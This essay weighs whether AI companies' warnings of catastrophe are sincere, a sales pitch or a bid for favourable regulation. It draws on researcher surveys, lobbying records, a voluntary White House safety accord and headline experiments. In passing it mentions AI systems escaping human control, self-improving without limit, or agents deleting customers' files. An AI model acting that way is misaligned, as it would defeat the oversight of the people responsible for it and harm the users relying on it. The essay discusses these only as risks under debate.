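People may be less patient with false alarms from AI labs than with those from tornado forecasters, because labs sell the technology they warn about. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described an event that had not happened as predicted, which many treated as an understandable mistake. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of them spoke of being lied to. People who already suspect a lab's motives will probably think its failed warnings had no good cause.

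Waiting for better evidence can prevent false alarms, but it can also lead to missed or late warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes this trade-off among forecasters, who have cut false alarms while missing more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice affected casualties about equally. A lab that waited until it was certain might well warn too late. If a lab correctly estimates a danger at 10%, nothing will happen nine times out of ten, so an uneventful outcome is poor evidence that the warning was unreasonable.

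### Warnings that prevent the harm

If people act on a warning, they may prevent the event that would have proved it right. If engineers warn that a dam is about to fail and the operator lowers the water, the dam may stand, and anyone who looks only at the outcome will count the warning as a false alarm.

How much a listener should learn from whether harm follows a warning depends on whether people took precautions. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. If it is real, harm follows 80% of the time when nobody acts and 10% of the time when people take precautions. If it isn't real, no harm follows. After a period without harm, the listener's estimate should drop to about 17% if nobody acted, but only to about 47% if people took precautions.

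The argument that a warning prevented the harm is easy to abuse, since anyone whose prediction fails can make it. It is credible only if people took precautions that could have prevented the harm and some evidence of the danger remains. For example, inspectors can look for cracks in a dam that didn't fail. If a lab warns that its model can break into widely used software, and companies then repair the flaws it found, other engineers can examine those flaws and judge how serious they were. A warning that a future system might escape human control leaves much less to inspect, particularly if nobody ever builds the system.

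### What the calculation leaves out

The worked example treats danger as either real or not, but listeners mean different things by the word. One may be thinking of extinction and another of a wave of computer crime. If the first ends up putting the probability of danger at 2% and the second at 60%, they may not disagree about anything. A warning can't lead both to a sensible belief unless it names the harm and the period it covers.

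Many warnings also combine a claim about capability with a claim about harm. When a lab says that its model is so good at hacking that it is dangerous, listeners have to judge both whether the model is that good and whether it would then do serious damage. Suppose a listener sees a 30% chance that the model is that good and, if it is, a 20% chance that it would do serious damage. Their estimate of serious damage is then 6%. If an outside test fully convinces them of the capability, the estimate rises to 20% and stays there until they learn something about the harm.

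A lab's motives may also differ between claims about capability and claims about harm. Customers pay for capability, so a lab has an obvious reason to exaggerate it, while its reason to exaggerate the harm is less clear. Capability is also far easier for outsiders to check. AISI could confirm that GPT-6 Astra was able to break into a well-built network, but the resulting harm depends on who gets access to the model, whether its safeguards hold, and how quickly defenders can use similar systems to protect themselves.

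## The argument that warnings advertise the product

Some critics think that a lab's motive to exaggerate what its product can do also explains the talk of extinction, since a system that could threaten humanity sounds worth buying and funding. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He writes that AI is enormously expensive, that its business model is still speculative, and that investors will profit only if people adopt it throughout their working and private lives. People will do that only if they think AI is extraordinarily good, and he argues that warnings of extinction suggest it is: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." He therefore counts the warnings from Coxon and Amodei as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

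The stock market listings that Burke linked to the warnings make the argument more pressing. A company about to sell shares has to persuade investors that its future profits justify the price, which takes a very ambitious story if the price is a trillion dollars or more. In an essay published on 9 October, Serazio described both Anthropic and OpenAI as still eyeing a listing.

### How "criti-hype" changed its meaning

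Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology in society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology's power. The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps "flogging to investors". The "ray" is the overblown claim that Meta's technology is extremely good at making people buy things. Critics who accuse Meta of controlling people's minds are repeating the claim that attracts its investors, even though they may think they are opposing the company.

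In that example the critic is an outsider who believes the advertising. VICE came closer to the present argument when it interviewed Vinsel about criti-hype and AI. It described the idea that such technologies could ruin us all as "what people tell you when they're selling something". By October 2026 the term was being used for sellers' criticism of their own technology. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the campaign group Pull The Plug, defines criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

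The two meanings call for different evidence. Showing that an outside critic is spreading hype requires only evidence that the claims are inflated, but showing that a lab is promoting itself also requires some sign that the lab gains from them. Jones cites press coverage as the gain, noting that companies would pay a high price for a tenth of the column inches these predictions receive. But coverage is worth paying for only if it makes people think better of the product, and most companies would pay to avoid headlines saying that their product might kill everyone.

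### Two accusations that conflict

Critics who call the warnings advertising often make two accusations that can't both be true of the same warning. One is that AI is much weaker than the labs imply, so the labs are using fear to oversell it. The other is that AI is as powerful as the labs say and they still profit from saying so. Jones mostly makes the first accusation, writing that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement and that the harms the industry predicted have not happened. Yet he also calls the existential threat "very real", with AI building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure as examples. Serazio is more consistent, accepting that the risks can be real and arguing that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising.

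Later evidence has undercut the accusation that AI is weak. AISI's tests supported OpenAI's description of Astra's hacking ability, and other evidence suggests that this was not an isolated case. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had also been too cautious. The only group that had been too optimistic was, mostly, company leaders. Things they expected within six months took between six and 18, which Todd considers a small error.

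A threefold delay might not seem small to a customer with a deadline, but a product that arrives a year late is still real. Todd has some personal stake in this conclusion because readers had accused him in 2025 of believing company hype, though he also judges his own forecasts to have been too slow. His comparison covers only what AI can do, so leaders who were nearly right about capability could still be badly wrong about the chance of extinction.

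Serazio allows that AI may be as strong as the labs say, so no test of capability can refute his version of the argument. His argument depends on whether customers and investors respond to fear. It is a mistake to infer that an AI capable of ending civilisation can also handle emails, since GPT-6 Astra was far more reliable at breaking into AISI's network than at everyday chores. Customers may still make that inference if they judge AI as they would a person, which Dreyfuss and Raux found people tend to do.

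Whether a warning advertises the product also depends on the danger it describes. A lab that warns its model can find flaws in well-defended software is telling security teams that the model is good at a job they pay people to do. But a warning that nobody knows how to make a future model pursue what its makers intend gives customers reason to doubt that the product will do what they ask. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is a warning of this second kind, and it is unlikely to help sales. A defender of Serazio could reply that such warnings concern future systems, so a lab can use them to promise investors growth without disparaging its current product. Hubinger did say that the risk from current models was low.

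Labs that simply wanted to look powerful would have better material than warnings. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence of ability and doesn't suggest that the product could kill its users. Companies' television advertisements don't seem to mention danger either. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. He describes advertisements in which AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. These commercials are aimed at consumers, so they reveal little about how the labs approach investors, but they are good evidence of what the industry believes will sell to the public.

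### Whether independent experts are as worried

On 15 October, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to these arguments and to claims that the labs issue warnings to win favourable rules or distract from present harms. He called all of these stories "clearly false". He argued that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, that lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

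Alexander's main evidence about experts is the 2024 survey by the research project AI Impacts, in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He adds that most of them were academics without a company affiliation and that 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that all the respondents had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts has repeated the survey with nearly identical questions since 2016 and has described the 2023 round in most detail.

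In that round, AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. One of several questions about extinction asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

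The response rate was 15%, and worried researchers could have been more willing to take part. If those who saw at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, a reported share of one half would correspond to a true share of one quarter. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that the bias was so large. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the survey team paid respondents so that people without a strong interest would also reply. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no obvious reason to take part out of worry, also gave a median of 5%.

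The survey's wording may have pushed answers upwards. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reports criticism that asking researchers for a probability of extinction encourages alarming results. AI Impacts replies that different wordings produced medians of 5% or 10%, and that half of the respondents had answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that one odd phrase produced the result. But every version mentioned extinction or a similar outcome, so the answers can't show how many researchers would have raised it themselves.

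The labs may have contributed to researchers' fears, but they are unlikely to be the main source. The survey's median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016, when OpenAI was new and Anthropic did not exist, as in 2023.

A reader can therefore ignore every statement by a lab and still find substantial concern in the field. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger to sell AI, but weaker evidence that outsiders are "just as" concerned. AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% among researchers in both industry and academia, but the staff who spoke up in September were far more alarmed. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within the next ten years, so a professor who answers 10% in the survey could still consider his figure far too high.

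Other researchers, who ran a larger survey with more than 4,000 respondents, have complained that the range of views among AI researchers was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", some of whom lead AI companies, according to Tech Brew (2025). AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%, so its results need at least as much caution. Opinion may have moved towards the labs' position since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

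Alexander also names individual experts, some of whom are less independent than others. Bengio is an academic who turned to activism over the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, worked at Google until 2023. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit. Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) that Christiano said in September he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But Christiano and Amodei had written a paper on AI safety together, and in 2017 they were the only two members of OpenAI's safety team. People who leave a lab lose much of their motive to promote it but not the beliefs they formed there, so agreement between former colleagues is weaker evidence of danger than agreement between strangers.

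LeCun doesn't fit the advertising theory well. Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. If fear were a reliable way to sell AI, LeCun would have a good reason to encourage it.

### What Amodei said before he had a company

The 2013 transcript shows that Amodei took the danger seriously before he worked in technology. By July 2017 he worked at OpenAI, so commercial interest is harder to rule out in his statements from then, but they closely resemble his later proposals. He said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he worked mainly on safety and wanted competing organisations to cooperate on it. He feared an "arms race" in which they would neglect safety to be first. In his essay of September 2026, he also asks competing labs to agree on safety standards.

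Alexander also quotes a New Yorker account of people at OpenAI pursuing the idea. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to executives that labs might form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

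This is one man's recollection of a meeting nine years earlier. If it is accurate, at least one senior person at OpenAI regarded safety as a distraction from fundraising. That person may have missed a commercial opportunity that others noticed later, but the episode is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI developed its concern about catastrophe as an investment pitch.

This is good evidence about whether Amodei believes what he says, but it has less bearing on how a company uses his belief. A company may still advertise a sincere belief because it attracts customers. Serazio could accept all of Amodei's history without giving up his argument, since he never claimed that the sales pitch had to be deliberate.

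### Whether warnings bring in money

Alexander's remaining claim, that such a plan would be foolish, depends partly on whether the plan would make or lose money. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, from early 2026, executives who call AI immensely powerful and even dangerous reinforce the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. Axios considers this message effective for fundraising but frightening to consumers. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, described the warnings as partly fundraising and partly self-justification, with probably "a little part ego, too".

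Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and its planned listing could value it at several times as much. Its leaders warned about AI repeatedly during the year, but its models also became far more capable, and investors would have paid more for the company whatever Amodei had said. Leaders who play down the danger, such as LeCun, have also raised plenty of money. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, evidently thinks fear is bad for business, since he complains that low public trust in AI is helping China pull ahead.

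Economists could test the fundraising claim more directly with an event study, which would compare a company's share price just after a warning with the price expected without one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded in September, so neither had a daily share price to study. Once the companies list, researchers will still have to separate the effect of a warning from that of other news, such as model releases, which both labs made soon after their September warnings.

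The most plausible benefit comes from a more modest message, that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors' models. A buyer who worries about leaked data or an agent deleting files has good reason to pay extra for a careful supplier. That buyer doesn't need to believe that AI could cause extinction, but general alarm about AI could make Anthropic's reputation for caution more valuable. When Amodei praised Anthropic's safety record in his warning to the Security Council, he was in effect comparing it favorably with its competitors, whether or not he meant it as a pitch.

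To measure this benefit, a researcher could show corporate buyers identical descriptions of a model's price and performance, add a warning about catastrophic risk for a randomly chosen half, and ask each buyer which supplier they would choose. A second experiment could replace the warning with evidence of better safeguards. If only the evidence of safeguards attracted buyers, Anthropic could be profiting from its reputation for safety without profiting from its warnings about extinction.

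### What the warnings cost

The public's opinion of AI is poor. Axios cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively, making it less popular than US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 presidential election. Gioino cites a later Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up sharply from the year before. Trust in businesses' use of AI had also fallen after two years of gains.

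It is uncertain how much the warnings contributed to public dislike of AI. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the chief executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Amodei, in a post that Gioino describes, instead blamed the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it had promised, such as cures for diseases. Both men had an interest in their answer, since Sacks opposed much of what Amodei wanted from government and Amodei was defending his own conduct. People also have reasons to dislike AI that don't depend on talk of extinction, including the threat to their jobs. Axios reports that over 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39% of Americans, and calls the fearful story largely American. That fits Sacks's view, but the countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of executives' statements.

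Gioino's comparison with airlines suggests why a company might prefer not to talk about risk. The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against any hint of danger in their advertising. They avoided pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work because these might make passengers think of a crash. In the 1980s Pan Am broke with this practice by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Gioino argues that Amodei is making a similar mistake, because each time he associates Anthropic with safety he reminds people that AI might be unsafe.

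The comparison with airlines works better for some AI dangers than for others. A nervous passenger can avoid a plane crash by staying at home. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone gains almost no protection by cancelling a ChatGPT subscription, because they would die whether or not they subscribed. Talk of extinction may therefore reduce sales much less than talk of crashes would, while still making people vote for strict rules. This could help explain why a Quinnipiac poll that Gioino cites found that AI use kept growing although more than three-quarters of Americans trusted it only rarely or sometimes. A warning that an AI agent might delete a customer's files is much more like a warning about plane crashes, because the customer can avoid the danger by not using the agent.

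Plaintiffs can also use a company's warnings against it in court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. To support their case, they quote the companies' leaders saying the technology could threaten humanity.

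Whatever the court decides, the suit gives the companies a reason to say less, because a leader who has publicly described a danger will find it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it. A lab that issued warnings only to impress investors would have been taking a strange risk just before a listing, when lawyers examine every statement that might lead to litigation. But the companies may have judged that hiding a danger they believed in would expose them to worse lawsuits.

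Together, these drawbacks make it unlikely that frightening people is an effective way to sell chatbots. It could still help a company raise capital, because investors might value the company more highly for its apparent power and tolerate some public hostility, much as investors in weapons manufacturers do. Confidently judging whether the warnings are profitable would require measuring both the gains from investors and corporate buyers and the losses, but Serazio, Alexander and Axios give no figures for either.

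### Sincere people can still choose their moment

In a thread that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon reported that the labs' leaders sound more frightened in private than in public. If the labs were using fear as advertising, the reverse should be true. Coxon is one former employee, but Marks's remark that more senior staff were more concerned is consistent with his account. Coxon's account suggests that commercial pressure may make the warnings milder.

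Even so, sincere people decide when to speak and which of their beliefs to emphasise. An executive who fears both misuse by criminals and a loss of control can talk mostly about criminals, because that danger makes the company look like a responsible guardian of something valuable, while a loss of control makes it look reckless. The executive can also hold back a worrying test result until the company has a safeguard to announce with it. Neither choice involves lying, and evidence about what the executive believed in 2013 can't show whether they made either one.

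Selection by investors could produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. Suppose ten founders sincerely describe AI in ten different ways, and investors prefer the two who make it sound most momentous. Ten years later, those two will have the largest companies, and the public will hear mainly from them. Both could truthfully show that they held the same views before they had any money. This is perhaps the most defensible reading of Serazio's "intentional or not". Alexander's evidence about Amodei's past doesn't count against it, but his evidence about independent researchers does, because nobody selected them for their ability to impress investors.

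Timing is easier for outsiders to examine than motive. They could list a lab's warnings alongside its funding rounds, product launches and internal discoveries, and see which of these the warnings tend to follow. A lab that warned soon after alarming test results, even when it had nothing to sell, would look more like it was reporting its findings than advertising. The main obstacle is that labs decide when to disclose their test results. Jones complains that the people who say their technology may kill everyone also keep it secret, and that criticism is fair whether or not the warnings are advertising. Continuing access for outside evaluators, which Amodei promised in September, would let someone other than the lab record when the lab first saw the danger.

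## The argument that warnings win favourable rules and divert attention

A warning can also benefit a lab by changing what governments do. Some critics say the labs frighten politicians into writing rules that only large companies can meet. Others say that talk of extinction distracts politicians and journalists from the harms AI already causes. Critics who make the first accusation mostly want less regulation of AI, while those who make the second mostly want more.

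### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or firm shapes rules to serve itself instead of the public. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of it on 14 October 2025. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes his claim that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

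He was answering an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Clark had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He also urged AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. Anthropic may well agree with the administration in those areas, but that doesn't answer the charge about start-ups.

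Sacks also has an interest in the matter, as a venture capitalist who invests in start-ups. As with the labs, this is a reason to check his claim rather than reject it. The parts that can be checked are whether Anthropic helped bring about the state laws and whether those laws burden small companies more than large ones.

### How a rule can protect the companies it regulates

Complying with a rule often costs a small company almost as much as it costs a large one. Suppose every AI developer has to spend $5 million a year on tests, lawyers and reports. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue, while one with $20 million would spend 25%. If the small company leaves the market and the large one wins its customers, the large one may gain more than it spends on complying. Its executives could want the rule for this reason even if they also sincerely feared the technology.

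The effect is much weaker if the rule exempts small developers, and it matters less in an industry that is already expensive to enter. In an invented example, if training a competitive model costs $1 billion, another $5 million for compliance adds only 0.5% to the cost of entry. Delay could matter more than paperwork, because a newcomer with one model and no other income has to keep paying its staff while it waits for approval, whereas an established lab can go on selling its previous model. The details of a rule therefore matter more than whether a large company supports it.

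### What the companies lobbied for

California's SB 1047 was an early test of whether large AI companies wanted rules that only they could meet. Under the 2024 bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Companies that wanted such rules should have liked the bill, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

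Newsom vetoed the bill. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, report that he worried about burdening the state's AI companies and about innovation. He also objected that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might be just as disruptive.

Anthropic then supported narrower laws. Amodei writes in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the company helped to pass SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He describes these as transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Sacks was therefore right that Anthropic had promoted state regulation.

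The claim about start-ups is weaker. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes almost every start-up. A better complaint is that a growing company might eventually have to follow different rules in many states. A single federal standard would solve that problem, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has advocated one for transparency.

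Political spending doesn't fit a joint campaign for strict rules either. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws and started with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for further proposals. Anthropic is trying to buy influence over the rules, but so are its opponents, who started with more money.

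Companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Amazon can afford any compliance department, so they would have gained a lot from rules that shut out small competitors. Yet their leaders mostly dismissed the danger of extinction from AI. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos called the idea "overhyped" in 2018, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving. By the end of 2024 Elon Musk was the only head of a very large technology company who openly called AI an existential risk. Even Altman, who in 2015 had described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, said in November 2023 that he didn't think everyone would go extinct.

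That picture still holds in part. Altman has changed direction again, as his speech to the Security Council showed. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that he and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan for slowing down. Google, Meta and Nvidia have since signed a safety agreement with the White House, but a company can promise to hire an auditor without warning that its product might kill everyone. The executives who give that warning still mostly run companies whose founders worried about superintelligence from the start. This is hard to explain if warnings are a tool that any large company can use against small ones.

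### Who would bear the cost of Amodei's proposals

Anthropic could still want rules for reasons that Microsoft doesn't share, so each of its proposals needs checking. In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes and asked for an American system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified outsider would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, and Amodei wanted safeguards against political favouritism in these decisions.

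His September essay added evaluators working inside the labs and limits on the pace of progress. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would also include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei wanted the United States to keep its export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety.

The table shows who would probably bear the cost. These judgements are inferences from the proposals, and the details of any law could change them.

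| Proposal | Effect on Anthropic | Competitors it would burden most |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside tests, with power to block a release | Covers all its frontier models | Newcomers to the frontier with only one model to sell |
| Strong security for model weights | Small, because it already keeps them secret | Developers that publish their weights |
| Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic accepted them first | None, unless governments require them |
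| Limits on the pace of progress | Slows its own research | Depends on the kind of limit |
| Export controls | Little direct cost | Chinese developers |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A law that made every frontier developer guard its weights would, if taken literally, stop companies from publishing them. It would barely affect Anthropic but could end some competitors' whole approach. It would also hurt start-ups that build products on free models, even if it never mentioned them. There is a real safety argument for the rule, since nobody can recall weights after publication, but the rule also gives Sacks's suspicion its strongest support.

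Limits on pace are harder to judge. Suppose a competitor is six months behind Anthropic and both improve at the same steady rate. If a law halves everyone's rate, the competitor will need twelve months to reach Anthropic's current level, so Anthropic's lead in time doubles. A ceiling on capability would shrink the lead, because Anthropic would have to stop there while the competitor caught up. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant that no lab should lose by being careful, but preserving each lab's advantage would also preserve the leader's position.

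Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. His objection, nearly the opposite of Sacks's, is that the industry should not regulate itself.

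Amodei's theory makes his safety and commercial motives difficult to separate. He believes that Anthropic can lead other companies to adopt safer practices by example, and that this "works better if you are the leading company". On that view, whatever keeps Anthropic ahead also helps safety. He may well be right, but the theory would appeal just as much to a company that only wanted to stay ahead.

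The best evidence for his position is Anthropic's work with the evaluators, which had begun by November. Anthropic bound itself before its competitors did, whereas a company seeking only regulatory capture would wait until everyone else had to accept the same constraints.

### From "hoax" to a voluntary accord

The federal government had little interest in new rules. In September, President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax designed to help China, and ABC News reports that Sacks blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". OpenAI's representatives were telling reporters that the labs would need independent auditors if the government would not regulate.

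On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely.

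*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to hold a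 meeting of an independent board committee by the same date. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

If the warnings were meant to impose expensive rules on small competitors, they have failed so far. The Accord doesn't bind any company that didn't sign it. Anthropic did not get compulsory testing or a government power to block releases, and Amodei called the agreement only "a start". Sacks was much happier, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Nvidia and Meta got the same terms as Anthropic without campaigning for regulation.

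The result fits Karpf's worry better. The companies that most needed supervision got to choose and pay their own auditors, and politicians could say they had acted. OpenAI got roughly the fallback it had asked for. But an outcome that suits a company doesn't prove that the company planned it, and Anthropic later outlined binding legislation in November, which would have been odd if its goal had been self-regulation.

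Regulatory capture could still come later. A company worth a trillion dollars can easily afford an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but these would be a serious burden for a developer with thirty employees. If Congress ever turns the Accord into law, whether it exempts small developers will be good evidence of whom the law serves.

### The claim that extinction crowds out present harms

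Sarah Shoker objected that talk of existential risk diverts attention from present dangers. She told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than the environmental effects of data centres, uncontrolled hacking, mass surveillance and the use of AI in war.

Hacking is an odd item on that list, because the Hugging Face break-in was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. The break-in embarrassed a competitor, but he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. His June essay also discusses job losses, surveillance and rules for autonomous weapons. On data centres, he comes closer to what Shoker describes. Anthropic has promised to absorb increases in electricity prices, but Amodei calls public hostility to the buildings "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI".

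In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies found a new method, which is to draw attention to enormous future dangers so that current ones look small and only the makers of the technology seem able to control it.

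Kayser-Bril's main example is the EU's AI Act. In early 2023, politicians were negotiating the Act and discussing discrimination, polluted information and deepfakes. That March, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed the call observed it. In September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril writes that she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. He doubts that the executives met in secret to plan this and thinks it more likely that they noticed such warnings worked.

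The speech is good evidence that the labs' language reached the top of European politics, but not that it weakened the law. The AI Act took effect in 2024 with duties covering uses such as hiring and labelling deepfakes. The Commission made its main proposal to loosen the Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. Pressure to help European companies compete is a simpler explanation for that proposal.

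Journals and legislators have made similar complaints. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that said "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Britain's House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

### Experiments with headlines

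Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings divert the public's attention. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

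Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have rated those harms lower.

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their effects on views of immediate harms were small and inconsistent.

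| Rating of immediate harms after reading about extinction | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Size of the impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

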